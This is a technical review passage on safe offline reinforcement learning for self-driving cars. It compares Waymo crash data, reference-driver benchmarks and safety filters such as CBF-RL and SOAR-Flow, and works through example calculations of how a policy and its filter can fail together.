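None of this evidence measures the driving policy alone. Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and lidar with detailed maps, and remote staff help in ambiguous situations. An independent validation layer checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can reject it. Waymo uses reinforcement learning in parts of this system, but its record does not test offline RL. A policy learned from Waymo's public recordings has none of these supports, so the fleet's crash rate does not show how safe that policy is.

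### Which collisions a driver could have avoided

Zero collisions is also the wrong standard for a car in traffic, because other drivers can hit it. About half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and these have fallen by only 48%, compared with 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. In Jang's sample of more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle.

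Waymo and Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) developed a reference driver called ReD, a computer model of how a person responds to sudden danger, to separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones. Waymo likens it to a crash-test dummy for behaviour (Dent, 2026, *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*). According to IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* (2026), earlier models usually covered only one part of the response, such as reaction time or steering. ReD models the whole response, within human limits, from recognising danger and predicting how the situation will develop to choosing whether to brake, swerve or do both.

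The researchers compared ReD with people in three situations: a car ahead brakes suddenly, an oncoming car enters the lane, and another car fails to yield. Given the same information as the human drivers, ReD had realistic braking reaction times and chose between braking and steering much as they did. This makes it a fairer standard than the expert driver of Mei and colleagues, which was given the other cars' future movements.

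Suppose a car is driving at 15 m/s when another car fails to yield and blocks the lane. With braking at 8 m/s², a car that reacted instantly would stop in about 14 m. A reference driver, meaning an attentive person who takes one second to react, would need about 29 m. If the other car appears 35 m ahead and the policy hits it, the policy has failed, because the reference driver would have stopped. If it appears 20 m ahead, the reference driver would have crashed too, so a policy that collides still meets the human standard. It fails the stricter standard of avoiding every collision that is physically avoidable, because a car that reacted instantly would have stopped in time.

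Waymo already uses the model to compare its cars with human drivers, and TU Delft's Arkady Zgonnikov expects that regulators could turn it into measurable requirements. Three situations are a narrow basis for such requirements, and Waymo helped build the model used to evaluate its own cars. The outcome also depends on when the comparison begins. A careful driver might have seen the side road and slowed to 10 m/s before the other car moved. That driver would have needed only 16 m to stop and would have avoided the crash at 20 m. If the reference driver takes over at the policy's speed, the test does not penalize the policy for already driving too fast.

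## Combining the three methods, and where the cases differ

Each of the seven systems in the table protects the car at a different point. None of them combines offline learning, a verification layer and adversarial training.

| System | Data and learning | Where safety enters | Guarantee | Disturbances covered | Test and collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Imitation to Optimization* | Waymo recordings, offline | Reward and conservative Q-values | None on collisions | None | 4.1% of 1,000 simulated scenes |
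| Noguchi and Yamamoto | Simulated drives through nuScenes scenes, offline | Reward and pseudo-expert | None | None in training | At best 35.8% of drives through ordinary scenes |
| Jiang and colleagues | Real test drives for the boundary, simulation for the policy | Cost during training | None for the learned boundary | One slippery surface | 0% of simulated runs, ten random seeds |
| Galesloot and colleagues | Generated datasets, offline | Shield applied before learning | Risk limit met with 90% probability | Uncertain transition probabilities | Four benchmarks without cars, scored by reward |
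| Krasowski and colleagues | highD recordings, interactive in log replay | Verification layer | No collision caused by the car, under stated assumptions | Any legal movement within physical limits | 0.0% of scenarios, own-fault collisions only |
| He and colleagues | Simulated, interactive | Adversarial training and safety mask | None proved | False sensor readings | 0 collisions in simulated highway drives |
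| *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* | Altered Waymo scenes, interactive | Adversarial training | A bound on reward, too loose to use | Hostile drivers | 15.9% of runs in recorded traffic |

The systems can't be ranked by their collision figures, because no two were tested the same way. Their guarantees are easier to compare. Guillen-Perez and the Toyota researchers trained complete driving policies offline, but without any guarantee about collisions. Galesloot and colleagues have a guarantee for an offline policy, but the largest problem they tested is Pacman. Krasowski and colleagues have the strongest guarantee in real traffic, but it comes from physical limits and traffic rules rather than the recordings, and their policy learned by trial and error.

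### The nearest thing to a complete system

No published system appears to have all three parts and to have learned from real recordings. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its system, SAGE (unrelated to Nie and colleagues' scenario generator of the same name), loads 500 Waymo scenes into a simulator, makes the surrounding traffic hostile much as CAT does, and hands control to a second policy when it predicts danger. The first policy then learns from what the second one did.

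The handover depends on a group of networks that predict the next state, the probability of a safety violation and the spread of their own predictions. Hu and colleagues call the weighted average of the probability and the spread fear. The second policy takes over when fear exceeds a threshold, which drops when recent predictions have been poor. For example, if the probability is 0.3, the spread is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and both count equally, fear is 0.4. If the threshold can range from 0.3 to 0.6, the first policy keeps control on a familiar road, where the threshold is near 0.6, but loses it on a very unfamiliar one, where poor predictions bring the threshold close to 0.3.

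In 100 test scenes with hostile traffic, the trained policy collided in 13.2% of runs, compared with 43.8% for the standard algorithm SAC. In ordinary recorded traffic, the rates were 8.8% and 21.2%. The test drives shown by Hu and colleagues ran without handovers, so these figures probably measure what the policy learned, not what a handover can prevent.

Two of the three parts are only loosely present. The policy learned by driving in the simulator, so this is not offline RL. The handover is not a verification layer either, because nothing checks the second policy's actions. In the Waymo experiment, that policy is another network trained by standard reinforcement learning, and SAC collided in 39.2% of the hostile training scenes. To measure uncertainty, Hu and colleagues average the spread that each network predicts and do not measure how far the networks disagree, so fear can stay low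 in a strange situation if every network is confidently wrong.

Researchers have tested all the pairs, though mostly away from real traffic:

- **Offline learning with a safety restriction.** Tayal and colleagues tested their learned filter on a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and only steers, using data from random steering. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Safety and Exploration Enhancement* (2021) added a restriction based on Lyapunov functions, which control theorists use to prove stability, and tested it in highway and parking scenarios.
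- **Offline learning with disturbed readings.** RORL defends simulated robots. Mohan and colleagues used real intersection recordings, but they attacked their policies without defending them, and the policies never controlled the car.
- **Adversarial training with a verification layer.** He and colleagues tested this pair on a simulated highway.

Offline RL can also help build the attacks. *SaFeR* (2026) uses it to estimate the states from which the tested car can still escape a collision, and its generator then avoids attacks that would make one inevitable.

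### A combined design

These parts could fit together as follows:

1. **Learn offline.** Train a policy on recorded traffic with a conservative method and a reward that penalizes danger.
2. **Train against disturbances.** Move the policy to a simulator built from the same recordings, and expose it to false sensor readings and hostile drivers. Leave out attacks that nobody could escape.
3. **Verify while driving.** Check each proposed action against everything that nearby road users could do within stated limits, allow for sensor error, and keep a verified emergency manoeuvre in reserve.
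4. **Log interventions.** At every step, store the state, the proposed action, the executed action and the result.
5. **Retrain.** Train on the log, then repeat the tests with the layer on and off before releasing the new version.

Only the first step is purely offline, because the second lets the policy act in a simulator and the fifth uses data from its own driving.

The log must pair each outcome with the action that was executed. Suppose the policy proposes to accelerate towards a slower car, the safety layer brakes instead, and there is no collision. If this safe outcome is recorded under acceleration, the next round of training will raise the Q-value of accelerating. *Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training its Q-networks on the executed action. It keeps the proposed action separately, as an example to correct.

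Interventions can also fall without any drop in collisions. Suppose a policy errs in 400 of 10,000 scenarios, and the layer catches 396 of these errors and misses 4. Retraining on the logged interventions removes 90% of the errors that the layer caught, so interventions fall to about 40. If retraining doesn't affect the kind of error that the layer misses, those 4 errors still lead to collisions, and the layer now misses 4 of about 44 errors, or 9%, instead of 1%.

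Engineers can reduce this problem by searching for failures without relying on the layer. Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure (2022) did this for adaptive cruise control in *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms*. They treated the policy as a black box, searched for simulated situations in which it failed, and resumed training on those situations. Repeated rounds significantly reduced collisions.

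### States that the recordings do not contain

When a filter changes an action, the car ends up in a state the policy would not have chosen. An emergency stop, for example, might leave it stopped in the left lane of a free-flowing motorway. Human drivers hardly ever stop there, so the policy's Q-values for that state are unreliable. Conservatism helps little, because its penalty applies only in recorded states. Either the filter must also bring the car safely back to speed, or the simulated training must include such stops.

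A milder form of the problem could arise constantly. The gap that RSS required in the earlier example is twice the usual human following distance, so a policy trained on human driving will keep trying to close it, and the filter will keep overriding the policy. In dense traffic, the filter would then control the car much of the time, using a rule designed to prevent crashes rather than to drive well.

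The obvious remedy is to turn the filter on during the simulated part of training, so that the policy trains on the states the filter leads to, but this has its own drawback.

### Training behind a filter

Training does not teach a policy to stop proposing unsafe actions if those proposals never have consequences. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in a simple simulation before applying its method to a humanoid robot. An agent had to cross a flat area to a goal without touching obstacles or walls. During training, a control barrier function limited how fast the agent could approach the nearest obstacle or wall.

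Suppose the agent is 1 m from an obstacle and the barrier permits an approach speed of 1 m/s per metre of distance. If the policy proposes 1.5 m/s, the filter reduces this to 1 m/s. In the simplest version of the training, the agent gets the same reward as if the policy had proposed 1 m/s.

CBF-RL adds a penalty for the proposal itself:

penalty = min(permitted speed − proposed speed, 0) + e^(−(correction/σ)²) − 1

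With σ at 0.5 m/s, as in the experiment, the first term is −0.5 and the rest is e^(−1) − 1 = −0.63, for a total of −1.13. The experiment multiplies this by 100, giving −113, while a step straight towards the goal earns at most 20. The agent still moves at the safe speed, but the policy now learns that the proposal was bad.

The table gives the share of 1,000 random test environments in which the agent reached the goal.

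| Used in training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

A policy trained with a safety filter did worse, once the filter was removed, than a policy trained with no protection. Krasowski and colleagues saw the same dependence in lane changing. The penalty removes most of this dependence. It also seems to account for most of the improvement in unfiltered success, since training with the filter as well added only 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance. The filter's contribution was clearer when random disturbances changed the agent's motion, with unfiltered success at 91.7% for the combined training and 87.6% for the penalty alone.

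Yang and colleagues then remove the filter from the finished robot, a Unitree G1, which walked around obstacles and climbed stairs without it. They argue that noisy position estimates and limited computing power make a filter hard to run on a humanoid. The case for removing it is weaker for a car. Pek and Althoff's BMW completed its checks within 26 milliseconds, and in the table, removing the filter from the best policy raises the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. Noisy measurements are still a problem for a car's filter, but an engineer can widen its margins to allow for them.

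### Learning to need fewer corrections

SOAR-Flow, a method from Li and colleagues, follows the combined design more closely than CBF-RL does, although it has no adversarial training. It first clones a conventional controller from recorded drives in ten MetaDrive scenarios, then continues to learn by driving in 20 other scenarios with a filter checking its choices. The policy proposes a target point up to 10 m ahead, and the filter predicts how the car would steer towards it. If the predicted path violates a barrier condition or ends where no safe backup exists, the filter searches for another target.

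Switching from offline to interactive learning causes trouble for conservative Q-values. If training has pushed them too low, established good behaviour can lose out to mediocre new behaviour. An earlier method, Cal-QL, stops lowering an action's value once it falls below the total reward that the recorded drive actually earned. SOAR-Flow makes this cut-off gradual by applying only a share of the downward pressure:

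share = Φ((Q − b) / σ)

Here b is the recorded total reward, σ is the predicted spread of total rewards, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If b is 300 and σ is 10, an estimate of 310 receives 84% of the pressure and an estimate of 290 receives 16%. Under Cal-QL, they would receive 100% and 0%.

The policy learns from the filter's corrections in two ways. When the filter replaces a target, the policy learns to propose the replacement. Another network predicts how often the filter will have to act, and the policy learns to keep that number low. This can teach it to slow down before a correction is needed. As the predicted number falls, both influences weaken, which lets the policy find better solutions than the filter's.

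In the next table, a safe drive is one that arrives without a collision, without leaving the road and without any other safety cost.

| Training | Safe drives, filter off | Steps corrected, filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Offline cloning only | 70.0% | 3.3% |
| Online learning from Q-values alone | 42.0% | 37.1% |
| SOAR-Flow without learning from replacements | 86.4% | 5.0% |
| SOAR-Flow without predicting corrections | 91.6% | 2.0% |
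| SOAR-Flow without calibration | 92.0% | 2.5% |
| SOAR-Flow | 100% | 0.7% |

A policy that learned from Q-values alone, with the filter active, performed worse than the clone it started from, and the filter had to correct more than a third of its steps. With the full method, the filter corrected 0.7% of steps. Those corrections were probably unnecessary in these scenarios, since the policy completed every test drive without the filter.

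The filter's guarantee holds only as far as its predictions are accurate. Li and colleagues prove how much prediction errors can weaken it. Suppose each step must preserve at least 90% of the clearance to an obstacle, but the real clearance can fall 5 cm short of that at every step. These shortfalls can accumulate to 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 cm, so the filter needs an extra 50 cm of margin to rule out contact.

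The researchers also tested a small uncrewed vehicle, starting from 24 drives by a human. After training the policy on two obstacle layouts, they froze it and tried it on a third, a bend with two obstacles. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs with the filter off. A conventional controller built around the same safety check succeeded in 17 and hit the second obstacle in one of its failures. A difference of two runs is too small to show that the policy is better, but the collision shows that the safety check can fail on a real vehicle. None of the tests included hostile drivers or deliberately false readings.

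### Two layered designs

The University of Waterloo thesis *Safety and Security of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* combines attacks with a filter. Its Optimism Induction Attack alters what a policy observes so that a dangerous situation looks safe, and it greatly impaired policies trained for adaptive cruise control. The defence trains policies first in a simple simulator and then in a more realistic one that includes such attacks. The filter, a control barrier function, adjusts throttle and brake together, and training penalises each adjustment, as in CBF-RL. The thesis reports better safety under disturbances and attacks, but its policies learned in simulators rather than from recorded traffic.

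*Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026, Chalmers University of Technology) leaves the policy unchanged and adds safety layers around it. A network estimates the collision risk of each action the policy proposes. The system executes low-risk actions unchanged. If the risk is moderate, it searches for a similar action with a lower estimated risk. If a collision looks likely and the obstacle is very close, a separate recovery policy takes over.

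This design suits a developer who can't retrain a policy, but ordinary recordings would not be enough to build it. Chen and Nan trained the risk network partly on random driving and on driving meant to cause collisions, because a competent policy avoids too many of the states the network must recognize. The table shows the share of episodes with a collision in two simulated mazes, averaged over three random seeds.

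| Protection | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| Small corrections only | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| Recovery only | 41.7% | 51.0% |
| Both | 30.7% | 40.3% |

With a simulated robot arm, the full system reduced the collision rate from 70% to zero in 100 episodes. It did worst against a disturbance that pushed the robot towards danger for five steps, whatever action the robot chose. In that case the rate fell only from 78% to 66%, because the layer works by changing the robot's actions and can do nothing until the push ends.

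### Safety margins that add up

Conservatism, robustness and verification each rule out actions for a different but reasonable reason, and together they may leave only braking. For example, a car may be waiting behind a parked van on a two-lane street as another car approaches. Few recorded drivers pulled out with an oncoming car at that distance, so conservatism lowers the estimated value of pulling out. Adversarial training lowers it again, because the oncoming car might be 5 m closer than the sensors report. The verification layer then blocks the manoeuvre because the other driver could accelerate, so the car stays behind the van.

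Two parts can also both allow for the same error. With the sensor errors assumed earlier, the RSS check requires a measured gap of 88 m at 30 m/s. If the policy has also learned, from false readings and penalties for corrections, to stay another 5 m back, the car keeps 93 m, or 3.1 seconds of headway, more than twice the usual human distance. Other drivers will move into such a gap, and each time the layer will make the car fall back again. Engineers could assign each error to only one part, but then nothing covers that error if the part fails.

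Nobody has measured how the three methods together affect progress. A car trained by He and colleagues averaged 30.9 m/s in dense traffic with adversarial training and a mask, so those two methods need not slow a car down. But their mask is weaker than RSS, and their policy did not learn from a fixed dataset, so its training did not discourage rare actions. Separate studies suggest that offline learning and verification may each reduce progress. Conservative Q-learning covered the shortest distance of any method in *DiDrive*'s unfamiliar town, and the verified lane-changing policies missed more of their goals.

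### When both parts fail together

Layers are attractive because their failure rates can multiply. Suppose a policy errs in 4% of scenarios, which is close to Guillen-Perez's collision rate, and a filter misses 1% of those errors. Collisions then fall to

0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004

or 0.04% of scenarios. In nine-second scenes, that is still one collision in 2,500 scenes, or about six hours of driving. Waymo's scenes are harder than ordinary traffic, but no company could release a car on that figure.

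The calculation requires the filter's miss rate among the policy's own errors. Engineers can use a 1% miss rate from general testing only if the filter is no more likely to miss when the policy makes an error. If they don't know whether that is true, then with a policy error rate of 4%, the collision rate could be anywhere from zero to 1%.

A shared sensor fault can raise the collision rate well above the product of the policy's error rate and the filter's miss rate. Suppose the sensors lose the vehicle ahead in 0.5% of scenarios. In those scenarios, the policy errs 80% of the time, and the filter always misses the error because it has no gap to check. This causes collisions in 0.4% of all scenarios. If all other errors and misses are independent, they add about 0.02 percentage points. The total is 0.42%, about ten times the product, even though the policy still errs in 4% of all scenarios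 and the filter would still let an unsafe action through in 1%.

The policy and the safety filter can fail together even when the sensors work correctly. A filter learned from the same recordings as the policy is likely to be wrong in the same rare states. A filter based on physics avoids that, but a driver who brakes harder than anyone in the data can both cause the policy to err and exceed the braking limit the filter assumes.

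The results from the Chalmers mazes provide a rough check of the multiplication. In the medium maze, small corrections alone left 74% of the original collision rate, and recovery alone left 67%. If the two layers worked independently, together they would leave 50%, or a collision rate of 31.0%. Chen and Nan measured 30.7%. In the large maze, the predicted rate was 37.3% and the measured rate was 40.3%. Independence is a fair approximation in these mazes, although both layers use the same risk network. But the rates varied by about 4.5 percentage points between seeds in the medium maze, and the standard tests included no sensor faults.

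Li and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. The policy trained with Cal-QL needed about seven times as many corrections as the SOAR-Flow policy, but accumulated 39 times the safety cost while training with the filter. This suggests that the filter failed more often per correction when the policy was worse. The comparison is crude, because the safety cost covers all of training, while the correction rate describes only the finished policy.

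A direct test would collect the policy's errors in simulation, with sensor faults and attacks affecting the policy and the filter at once, and count how many the filter misses. Showing with 95% confidence that the filter misses fewer than 1% of errors would require it to catch 300 independent errors in a row. A policy that errs in 4% of scenarios needs about 7,500 scenarios to produce that many. Retraining changes which errors the policy makes, so engineers would have to repeat the test for every new version.
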